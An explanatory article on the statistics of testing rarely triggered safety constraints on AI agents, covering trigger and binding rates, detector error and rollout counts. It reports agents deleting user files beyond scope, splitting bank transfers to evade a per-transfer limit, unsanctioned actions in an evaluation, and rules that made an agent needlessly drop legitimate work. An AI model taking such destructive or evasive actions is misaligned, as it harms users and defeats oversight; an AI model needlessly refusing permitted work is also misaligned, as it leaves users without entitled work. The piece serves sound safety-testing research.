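# How many test runs it takes to see a rarely triggered safety constraint act on an AI agent

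## What it means for a safety constraint to bind

A safety constraint on an AI agent is anything that developers or users impose on the agent to prevent a class of actions, such as deleting files unrelated to its task. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or calling outside services. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines agents in much the same way. Developers test a constraint by running the agent on tasks and watching what it does, but many constraints apply only in rare situations. A developer can run the agent a hundred times with the constraint and a hundred times without it, see no difference, and still know very little about whether the agent needs it. Working out how many runs are enough is a statistical problem that requires a few precisely defined terms.

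A rollout is one complete run of an agent on one task. The agent repeatedly reads the result of its last action and chooses the next one until it finishes or stops. Because a language model makes its choices partly at random, two rollouts of the same task can go differently.

Constraints come in four kinds, and one product may combine several. A prompt rule is an instruction in the text that the agent reads before it starts. A permission limit removes the agent's ability to do something. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex describes a default under which the operating system lets the agent write only inside the folder where the user is working. A gate or filter checks individual tool calls. Codex also has a gate, because it asks for approval before it edits files outside that folder. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the gate is a second AI model that allows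 or blocks file operations outside the project folder, while edits inside the folder skip this check. A trained-in prohibition is part of the model itself. OpenAI lists safety training as its remedy for actions by GPT-5.3-Codex that destroy data, and notes that a plain instruction like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command.

### An agent that must ask before deleting

Suppose a coding agent's prompt contains one rule, that it must ask before deleting anything outside its project folder. Users have reported such deletions by real agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records a user's report that Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted an entire drive while trying to clear a project cache. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists many more reports, including one that the Codex app for Windows deleted files from a user's Documents and Desktop folders after running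 into access errors. These reports establish that such deletions happen, but they give no rate, because nobody counted the rollouts in which nothing went wrong.

We know the invented agent's rates because we chose them. In one rollout out of 1,000, the agent reaches a point where deleting something outside the folder would help it finish, for example because the disk is full and an old cache sits in the user's home directory. This is a trigger state, meaning a situation where the constraint applies because a forbidden action is available and the agent might take it. The trigger rate, t, is the share of rollouts that reach a trigger state, so here t = 0.001.

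Without the rule, the agent deletes the files in half of those rollouts. With the rule, it asks whenever it would otherwise have deleted them. A violation is a forbidden action that the agent actually carries out, such as deleting the files without asking, so an attempt that a gate blocks does not count. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion, recording a loss of control only when an unauthorised action has an observable effect on the agent's surroundings. A developer can still learn something about the agent from blocked attempts. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a block is an intervention at the moment of execution and does not prove that the agent itself is safe.

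A constraint binds in a rollout when it changes the actions the agent executes. The binding rate, p, is the share of all rollouts in which this happens. For the invented agent, p is 0.0005, half of one in 1,000, because the rule changes the agent's actions only when it would otherwise have deleted.

Binding is hard to measure because the definition compares what happened with something that nobody observed. A record that a gate fired does not show that the constraint bound. In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each time they do, the gate has fired, but the command runs just as it would have without the gate. Users who approve a command have not always judged it harmless. When a research vendor inserted one plainly dangerous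 command into the prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 refused it.

A constraint can bind without preventing a violation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that bring predictions into the agent's decisions. In one test environment, the agent's action changed in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, while safety improved in 0% to 20%. The two shares have different denominators, so they can be compared only roughly. The same caution applies to a figure from Anthropic, which cites the roughly 10% of sessions with a blocked action at one customer, Gusto, as evidence that its automatic gate is useful. It may well be, but Anthropic earlier found that the gate blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate a session of 25 harmless actions has almost a 10% chance of containing a mistaken block.

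### Trigger rate times conditional effect

A developer can measure what a constraint contributes by removing or disabling it, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing violation rates, a method called ablation. The ablation effect is the increase in the violation rate over all rollouts when the constraint is removed or disabled. The conditional effect, d, is the increase among only the rollouts that reach a trigger state. For the invented agent, d = 0.5, because removing the rule raises the violation rate in trigger states from zero to one half.

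The two effects are connected by simple arithmetic. Write a for the violation rate in trigger-state rollouts without the constraint, b for the same rate with it, and c for the violation rate in all other rollouts. Then:

violation rate without the constraint = t × a + (1 − t) × c

violation rate with the constraint = t × b + (1 − t) × c

ablation effect = t × (a − b) = t × d

Strictly, c should be zero, since an agent cannot take a forbidden action that is not available. A nonzero c represents violations in situations the developer failed to recognise as trigger states. With the invented numbers, the ablation effect is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one rollout in 2,000.

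The subtraction is valid only if removing the constraint does not change how often rollouts reach a trigger state and has no effect outside trigger states. The first condition keeps t the same in both lines, and the second keeps c the same.

Both assumptions are familiar from A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, describe the standard method for a feature that few users ever meet: estimate the effect among the users who do meet it, then multiply by their share. They state the assumption that only those users can be affected, and they get equal shares in the two groups from random assignment. In one of their examples people open a promotional email before they see which discount it contains, so the discount cannot influence who opens it. A prompt rule offers no such guarantee,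 as the agent reads it at the very start and may work differently from the first step on. (The vocabulary of that field varies. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) reserves "trigger" for cases where the two versions produce different outputs, which is closer to binding than to reaching a trigger state.)

An experiment by Ying and colleagues illustrates the formula with real models. They ran five models through simulated office and engineering tasks, for a total of 1,200 rollouts. In half of the rollouts, the simulation offered a forbidden action that the agent could execute. Independently of this, the agent either kept its constraints in view or worked from a summary of its history that omitted them. When no forbidden action was available, there were no violations, with or without the constraints. When one was available, the violation rate was 9.33% with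 the constraints and 55% without them, a conditional effect of 45.7 percentage points. The difference over all rollouts was 22.8 points, half the conditional effect, as the formula requires when t = 0.5. This match is not evidence for the first assumption, because the experimenters built that assumption into the design by fixing t themselves. The ablation effect depends heavily on t. If the same agents met such an opportunity in one rollout out of 1,000, and behaved the same way when they did, the ablation effect would fall to about one rollout in 2,200.

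Replacing the history with a summary changes more than the constraints, so the researchers compared summaries that kept the constraints with summaries that omitted them in four task areas. The first kind led to no violations and the second led to violations in 87% of rollouts, so the missing constraints seem to be the cause.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the rollouts in which the agent did something outside the scope of the request. Some prompts included a block of text stating what the user had consented to. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing that block raised the rate for Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, from 0.0% to 17.1%. When the researchers varied the scenarios at random along five dimensions, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points. They describe the larger figure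 as an upper bound for a sensitive group of scenarios. The same kind of constraint on the same agent thus had less than a sixth of the effect with a different mix of scenarios, though this ratio is not a trigger rate, because the wording of the prompts also varied. The A/B-testing literature calls this kind of shrinkage dilution, and *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that it occurs whenever an analysis includes users whom the change could not affect.

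### What a small ablation effect can mean

Since the ablation effect is a product, very different constraints can share the same value. In each case below it is 0.0005.

| Case | t | Violation rate in trigger states, without → with the constraint | d | Violations per million rollouts, without → with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong constraint, rarely needed | 0.001 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | 500 → 0 |
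| Agent seldom misbehaves anyway | 0.5 | 0.001 → 0 | 0.001 | 500 → 0 |
| Constraint hardly works | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.499 | 0.001 | 250,000 → 249,500 |

A developer would notice the constraint that hardly works, because a quarter of a million violations remain. Counting violations over ordinary rollouts can't distinguish the other two, but their effects differ if the trigger rate changes. Suppose users start giving the agent maintenance work, and the trigger rate rises to 0.1. If d stays at 0.5, removing the rule would add a violation in one rollout out of 20. With d = 0.001, removing it can add violations in at most one rollout out of 1,000, even if every rollout reaches a trigger state. A developer who knows only the product of t and d can't predict which of these would happen.

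A small product also gives a test little power. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. A set of 100 rollouts of the invented agent without its rule would have only about a 5% chance of including even one deletion.

### Two sources of rarity

Violations can be rare because the dangerous situation seldom arises, or because the agent seldom makes the dangerous choice in a common situation. Research on rare failures divides along similar lines. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that arise from the model's random choices on one fixed input, and distinguishes this from work on failures that depend on which input the model receives.

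The invented agent's violations are rare because its environment rarely presents the full disk and the old cache together. When it does, the agent without the rule deletes the cache half the time. Real environments may be similar. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as classified by its own model. This suggests that constraints on irreversible actions are rarely triggered, but it doesn't give a trigger rate, because the figure counts single actions rather than rollouts and many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are legitimate.

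Out-of-scope actions can be rare because the agent seldom chooses them, even when they are available. All 500 scenarios in the main benchmark of Qu and colleagues put such an action within the agent's reach, yet the agent framework OpenHands, running the model MiniMax-M2.7, took one in only 0.2% of rollouts. The rate depends on both the model and the software around it. Another model, Sonnet 4.6, went out of scope in 1.1% of rollouts inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code.

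The two sources of rarity overlap somewhat, because an agent's earlier choices help determine which situations it reaches. An agent that looks for disk space outside its project folder finds more old caches than one that stays inside it. The distinction still matters a good deal when planning a test. If violations are rare because of the environment, the tester can fill the disk, plant an old cache, and see a deletion within a handful of rollouts once the rule is removed. But if half of all rollouts already reach a trigger state and the agent errs in one of every 1,000 of those, staging the situation only raises the violation rate from one in 2,000 rollouts to one in 1,000.

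## Choosing what to count

Before the first rollout, a tester has to decide which of four events to record: the rollout reaches a trigger state, the agent attempts the forbidden action, the constraint fires, or a violation takes effect. The counts for the invented agent, which would sometimes delete an old cache outside its project folder if unconstrained, depend on the kind of constraint. The table compares its prompt rule with a gate that blocks every such deletion, assuming that the agent gives up after one block.

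| Events per million rollouts | No constraint | Prompt rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger state reached | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deletion attempted | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Constraint fires and leaves a record | n/a | 0 | 500 |
| Deletion takes effect | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The rule and the gate prevent the same 500 deletions, but the logs would show 500 blocks from the gate and nothing from the rule. A developer who looks only at logs might conclude that the rule is idle. A prompt rule influences the model's choice of action, and no software runs at that point to log its effect. This rule leaves an indirect trace, because the agent asks the user a question, but with a real agent the question wouldn't show that the agent would otherwise have deleted anything.

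A trained-in prohibition is equally hard to see, apart from an occasional refusal in the transcript. How visible a permission limit is depends on its implementation. If the operating system blocks a write, the agent gets an error message that the tester can search for, but if the developer has removed the delete tool, there is no failed call to find.

Even a gate records only the signals its designers connect to it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a company's food-ordering agent. An AI judge read 220 of the agent's test conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and it never received the judge's notes.

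### Attempts and effects

Unlike a count of attempts, a count of effects describes the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave three coding agents tasks that involved a simulated service with forbidden routes. In 7 of the 45 runs without a gate, a forbidden request reached the service, which refused it in 3 of those runs. So attempts and effects can differ even when the tester blocks nothing.

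*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* measures attempted violations separately from violations that took effect. The researchers gave models control of a simulated bank ledger with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums to get around it. In one version, the software blocked forbidden transfers, and the researchers counted the blocked calls as attempts. In the other, the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through, and the researchers counted those as effects. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B attempted violations in 82% of runs, while violations took effect in 41%.

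The paper concludes that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe attempts, but the design doesn't support this. The 41% comes from the version in which the software blocked nothing, so every attempt there should have taken effect, and the two rates should be about equal. The exact halving may instead come from pooling the two versions, since the paper describes 50 runs per task type and condition but gives these rates for a total of 100. If 41 of the 50 runs in each version contained a violation, 82 of the 100 runs would contain an attempt, but only the 41 without blocking would contain one that took effect, even though the model misbehaved equally often in both versions. This is a conjecture, because the paper reports percentages and no counts.

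The paper's one worked example raises a different doubt, because the model's first transfer differed between two versions where it should have been the same. Asked to move $2,000, the model tried to send the whole sum at once in the version with blocking and sent $1,000 twice in the version without it. Yet the researchers had switched off random sampling, and they state that the model saw the same information in both versions. The example also shows that a count of blocks can miss an evasion, since a gate that compared each transfer separately with the limit would have let both $1,000 transfers through.

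### Attributing effects to a constraint that leaves no log

When a constraint is only text, someone has to judge its effect from the rollouts. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) wrote 15 rules based on 461 records of coding-agent failures and gave them to Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5. The rules only add instructions and don't block any actions. The agent worked through each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers sorted the 300 runs with the rules by the effect they thought the rules had.

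The reviewers found a safety gain in 129 runs, meaning that the rules prevented an abnormal action that occurred without them. In 29 of these runs, the agent also left legitimate work undone. The reviewers saw no effect in 139 runs and only harm in 32. Of those 32, the agent left legitimate work undone in 25, took a new abnormal action in 6, and did both in 1.

Every task contained a planted problem meant to provoke misbehaviour, so 129 out of 300 is not an estimate of how often the rules would help in ordinary use. The "abnormal" category is also broader than violations, because it includes unsupported claims in the agent's final report. More fundamentally, a run with the rules has no exact counterpart without them. If the agent misbehaves in two of its three runs without the rules and behaves well in one run with them, a reviewer can't tell whether the rules or chance made the difference.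 The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules. They agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but a shared expectation could have led them to the same wrong judgements.

Comparing totals avoids having to attribute the outcome of any single run to the rules. Abnormal behaviour occurred in 207 of the 300 runs without the rules and in 80 of the 300 with them, a fall of 127. The reviewers' labels imply a net gain of 122 runs (129 gains minus 7 losses), so the labels seem about right in total even if many individual ones are wrong. The totals still depend on the judgement of reviewers who knew which runs had the rules.

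A tester who counted only abnormal actions would have missed most of the rules' drawbacks. The agent needlessly refused or dropped legitimate work in 58 runs with the rules and in none without them.

### Actions or rollouts

The same records can give very different rates depending on whether one counts actions or runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. That is about 16 actions per 100 runs, but 8% of runs contained at least one. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs. AISI points out that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. The 10 runs are not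 independent events either, because some later runs reused what earlier ones had left behind, and this matters when calculating how many runs a test needs.

Trigger rates and binding rates are shares of rollouts, so a rollout with five deletions should count once. Counting individual actions also distorts comparisons between runs with and without a gate, because a blocked agent may try again. When Dhuri put a gate in front of the simulated service, agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 task steps but made 11 blocked requests in those steps. The number of actions is still worth recording as a measure of severity.

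Error rates also need a stated unit. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tests AI models as gates with 23 blocking rules, reports false alarms both per rule and per action. If each rule fired wrongly on 1% of harmless actions, the gate would interrupt between 1% and 23% of them, depending on how often the rules misfired on the same actions.

### When the detector makes mistakes

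Recognising a violation is a task in itself, whether a gate, an AI judge or a human reviewer does it. The detector's sensitivity is the share of real events it catches, and its specificity is the share of event-free rollouts it leaves unflagged.

Take the invented agent without its rule, with a true violation rate of 0.0005, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80%. If the detector never raises a false alarm, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004. Now suppose that it also flags 0.1% of the rollouts without a violation, for a specificity of 99.9%. A million rollouts would then give roughly these numbers:

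| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No violation | 1,000 | 998,500 | 999,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 998,600 | 1,000,000 |

The observed rate is 0.0014, almost three times the true one, and only 29% of the alarms are real. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, which falls as the event gets rarer. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of existing safety monitors' alarms were false across four monitor-dataset pairs. A larger share would be false on ordinary rollouts if violations are rarer there than in the datasets.

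A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per rollout is also hard to achieve. The agent in Dai and Wang's experiment made about 22 tool calls per run without the rules. If a gate checks every call and its mistakes are independent, it can wrongly flag only about 0.0045% of calls to stay at 0.1% of such rollouts. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for its gate on 10,000 real tool calls, which is almost 90 times as high.

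Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in two steps. The observed rate is the sum of the events caught and the false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

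true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the invented numbers, the formula gives (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004 / 0.799 ≈ 0.0005, the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to AI judges and notes that it is unbiased when the tester knows both error rates. Usually the tester has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers.

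For events this rare, the estimate of specificity must be very precise. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% but the tester estimates it at 0.14%, the corrected violation rate is zero. An estimate of 0.05% gives a corrected rate of 0.11%, more than double the true violation rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak detector. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.799, but the correction is still unreliable because subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate leaves a numerator close to zero.

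Suppose the tester measures specificity by checking 10,000 harmless rollouts by hand. About ten will be false alarms, and chance variation in that number alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.0004, nearly as large as the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001 would take more than 150,000 rollouts, and a tester who had read that many ordinary rollouts could have counted the violations in them directly. Edwards and colleagues have the same problem with a much more common event. They correct an HIV prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arises because the specificity estimate comes from only 32 uninfected people.

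The correction also fails when the detector flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, the gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that an observed rate of zero makes the corrected rate zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity.

Checking every alarm by hand is a better use of a reviewer's time. Someone who reads the 1,400 flagged rollouts will find the 400 real violations and discard the rest, so specificity no longer affects the estimate. Dividing by the sensitivity then accounts for the missed violations: 400 / 0.8 = 500. Errors in sensitivity distort the estimate less than errors in specificity do. Anthropic's gate missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Over that range, 400 confirmed violations would correspond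 to between 440 and 570 real ones. The miss rate could be higher still, because the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, not those that nobody noticed. Searching the unflagged rollouts for misses is hardly practical, as only about one in 10,000 contains a violation.

False alarms matter less when the tester compares rollouts with and without the constraint. If the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, false alarms raise both rates almost equally, and the difference shrinks only from 0.0005 to 0.0004. False alarms still add noise, so the test needs more rollouts. The detector's error rates may also differ between the groups, for example if an AI judge applies a stricter standard when the transcript contains the rule.

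For some violations, the tester can avoid most of these problems. A script that lists the files outside the project folder before and after each rollout will detect nearly every deletion, and the transcript shows whether the user had agreed to each one. Dhuri similarly based every verdict on records that the agents could not alter, and treated the agents' accounts of their own work only as claims.

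### Recording blocks without blocking

A gate that blocks an action changes the rest of the rollout. Anthropic's gate gives the agent a reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. The number of blocks therefore depends partly on how the agent reacts to being stopped.

Shadow logging removes this influence. The gate evaluates each action as usual and records what it would have blocked, but lets every action go ahead. The bank simulation handled forbidden transfers this way.

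A shadow rollout runs just as it would with the gate switched on until the first action the gate would have blocked, because the gate has not yet affected the agent. An active gate would have bound at that action, so the gate's binding rate is the share of shadow rollouts with at least one action it would have blocked. The developer needs only one set of runs to measure this rate. With the imperfect detector described above as the gate, the binding rate would be 0.0014, and more than two thirds of it would come from mistaken blocks.

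Later entries in the same rollout are harder to interpret because they follow an action that the active gate would have stopped. After deleting the cache, the agent has enough disk space and may try nothing else, whereas a blocked agent might have looked for a second cache. Running a new gate over saved logs has the same limit.

The method also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the gate. In three runs of Dhuri's experiment, an agent listed the processes on its machine and could have seen from the list that a gate was on. Two of those runs were among the five with blocked attempts, although in one of the two, the agent listed the processes only after its first requests had failed.

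A prompt rule can't run in shadow mode, because the agent has either read the rule or not. The nearest substitute is to remove the rule and add a gate that records deletions outside the project folder without blocking them. For the invented agent, the gate would record a deletion in 500 of every million rollouts. That rate equals the rule's binding rate only if the rule would have stopped every one of those deletions and changed nothing else. Because the deletions still happen, the tester should run the agent on a disposable machine with copies of the files.

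## Working out how many ordinary rollouts are needed

Without its rule, the invented agent deletes files outside its project folder in one rollout out of 2,000. The simplest way to see what the rule does is to remove it, run the agent on ordinary tasks and wait for such a deletion. Ordinary tasks come up in the same proportions as in deployment, so the agent runs into a full disk as rarely as it would with real users. To keep the arithmetic simple, we first assume that a script catches every deletion and that the rollouts are independent.

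Each rollout contains a deletion with probability p and no deletion with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so the chance that nothing happens in n rollouts is:

chance of no event = (1 − p)^n

If something happens in one rollout out of 2,000 on average, a tester who runs 2,000 rollouts has about a 37% chance (0.9995^2,000) of never seeing it.

To choose n in advance, the tester sets the chance of at least one event, 1 − (1 − p)^n, equal to the desired power and solves for n:

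n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p)

For the invented agent, about 3,220 rollouts give an 80% chance of seeing at least one deletion, 5,990 give 95% and 9,210 give 99%. The table lists the minimum number of rollouts for a range of rates. Its last column is for testers who want to estimate the rate, which takes far more rollouts than seeing one event.

| Rate of the event | 80% chance of seeing one | 95% | 99% | 25 events expected |
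|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 (the invented agent) | 3,219 | 5,990 | 9,209 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 160,943 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 2,500,000 |

If a rollout takes ten minutes, 5,990 of them take about six weeks on one machine, or ten hours on 100 machines. That is practical for many developers, but if the event were 50 times rarer, the rollouts would take three weeks on the same 100 machines. Comparing them with a second group of rollouts that keep the rule would take even more machine time.

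The formula applies to anything the tester records as present or absent in each rollout. Trigger states are twice as common as deletions here, so seeing one takes half as many rollouts. An imperfect detector increases the number needed. With a sensitivity of 80%, a 95% chance of detecting a deletion takes about 7,490 rollouts.

### What a clean record rules out

The same equation also works backwards. Suppose a tester has already finished n rollouts and seen no deletion. A high deletion rate would make that record unlikely, so the tester can rule out every rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the exact 95% upper bound:

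upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. The standard reference is *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. At n = 30, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. For thousands of rollouts, the difference is negligible.

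A hundred clean rollouts of the invented agent therefore rule out only rates above about 0.03, which is 60 times the true rate. The tester needs 5,990 clean rollouts to lower that bound to 0.0005, the same number that gives a 95% chance of at least one sighting when the rate is 0.0005.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent for medical imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

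A tester who watches for many kinds of violation at once needs a higher bound, because the chance of missing at least one kind grows with the number of kinds. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple version for M known kinds of event. With 95% confidence, every kind that did not occur in n rollouts has a rate below ln(M/0.05)/n. For one kind, this is the rule of three. For 20 kinds, the numerator is about 6, so the tester needs some 12,000 rollouts instead of 6,000 to get each bound down to 0.0005. M has to include the kinds that did occur, because which kinds go unseen depends on the data, and counting only those would make the bound too low.

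Engineers of safety-critical software found decades ago that some failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Supporting such a claim at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability, even for software with built-in redundancy. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that it is often impossible to demonstrate that software meets such requirements, even where it may. A rate of one in 2,000 is far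 higher than these, but a developer who wants to show a rate below one in ten million for an irreversible action would need 30 million clean rollouts.

### Seeing one event and estimating its rate

One deletion proves that the agent can delete files without its rule, but a tester can infer little from it about how often that happens. If a tester sees one deletion in 3,220 rollouts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 127,000 to one in 580, a more than 200-fold range.

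The number of events in n rollouts averages np, and for rare events its standard deviation is close to the square root of np. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is therefore about 1/√(np), which depends only on the expected number of events. A relative standard error of 20% requires 25 events, which takes the invented agent 50,000 rollouts on average. Even with exactly 25 deletions in 50,000 rollouts, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.00032 to 0.00074. Halving the standard error would take four times as many rollouts.

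The tester should decide what the runs are for before choosing how many to do. Someone who only wants to know whether the rule ever matters can plan enough runs to see it act once. A developer who has to predict how many users would lose files needs to know how often the rule acts, and seeing it act once or not at all won't provide that rate.

### The Bayesian version

The method for computing a 95% upper confidence bound gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. Many people read the bound as meaning that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, but that reading requires a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed before the test.

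Under the uniform prior, all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n clean rollouts, the updated distribution for the rate p is the beta distribution Beta(1, n + 1), with density proportional to (1 − p)^n. 95% of its probability lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or roughly 3/(n + 1), which is again 0.0005 for 5,990 rollouts. Under this prior, the probability that the next rollout contains a deletion is 1/(n + 2), which is still about 1% after 100 clean rollouts.

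Winkler and colleagues show that this close agreement with the confidence bound depends on the choice of prior. Statisticians have several priors that are meant to express ignorance, and these give different results when the data contain no events. Another popular choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives about 1.9/n instead of 3/n, so after 6,000 clean rollouts a tester using it would report 0.0003 instead of 0.0005. Both priors also put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is implausible for an agent that seldom leaves its folder.

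Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real knowledge. For the contrast agent, they centre it on the old agent's risk. With the same 167 patients, the upper bound that holds with 95% probability then falls from 1.8% to 0.11%. That may be reasonable when a new drug resembles an old one. For a safety constraint, a prior that favours low rates risks undue optimism because it assumes part of what the test is meant to find out, so the tester should at least also report the bound without it.

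An upper bound on a rate is also a poor substitute for the rate itself in later calculations. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder is 1.7% (the article prints 1.8%). With the authors' best estimate of the false-alarm rate, it is 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound makes the disorder look about a third as likely. A tester would make the same mistake by using the upper bound on a detector's false-alarm rate to decide whether an alarm is worth reading.

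### How far a clean result should move a belief

A tester often has two specific possibilities in mind, for example that the rule prevents a deletion in one rollout out of 2,000 or that it prevents none. The tester can compare them using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under one possibility divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

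Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, calculates this ratio for tests that find nothing. One example compares a harm rate of 0.001 with a rate of 0.0005 after 520 clean trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

likelihood ratio = (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% probability afterwards. For rare events, the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of rollouts times the difference between the rates. The difference between the invented agent's true rate and zero is also 0.0005, so 520 clean rollouts without the rule would again give a ratio of 0.77. It takes 1,386 clean rollouts to halve the odds that the rule matters and about 4,600 to divide them by ten. How far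 the odds must fall before a developer acts depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Kaur also applies the formula for a clean record to eight test suites. The audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumes the same harm rates for all of them, so it can't rank them by quality. One of the eight, XSTest, measures needless refusals rather than harm. The table shows how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean record. The figures are from the preprint and match a recalculation, except for the column for the invented agent's rate, which was added here.

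| Suite | Trials | Rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 35% | 81% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep this chance below 5% for a harm that occurs once in 100 trials, but none is large enough for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. Kaur says the suites are too small for rare harms by a factor of about 1,000. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 trials, keeping the chance below 5% takes about 300,000 trials. Kaur's figure is right for the smallest suite at that rate, but the largest suite is too small by a factor of about 140.

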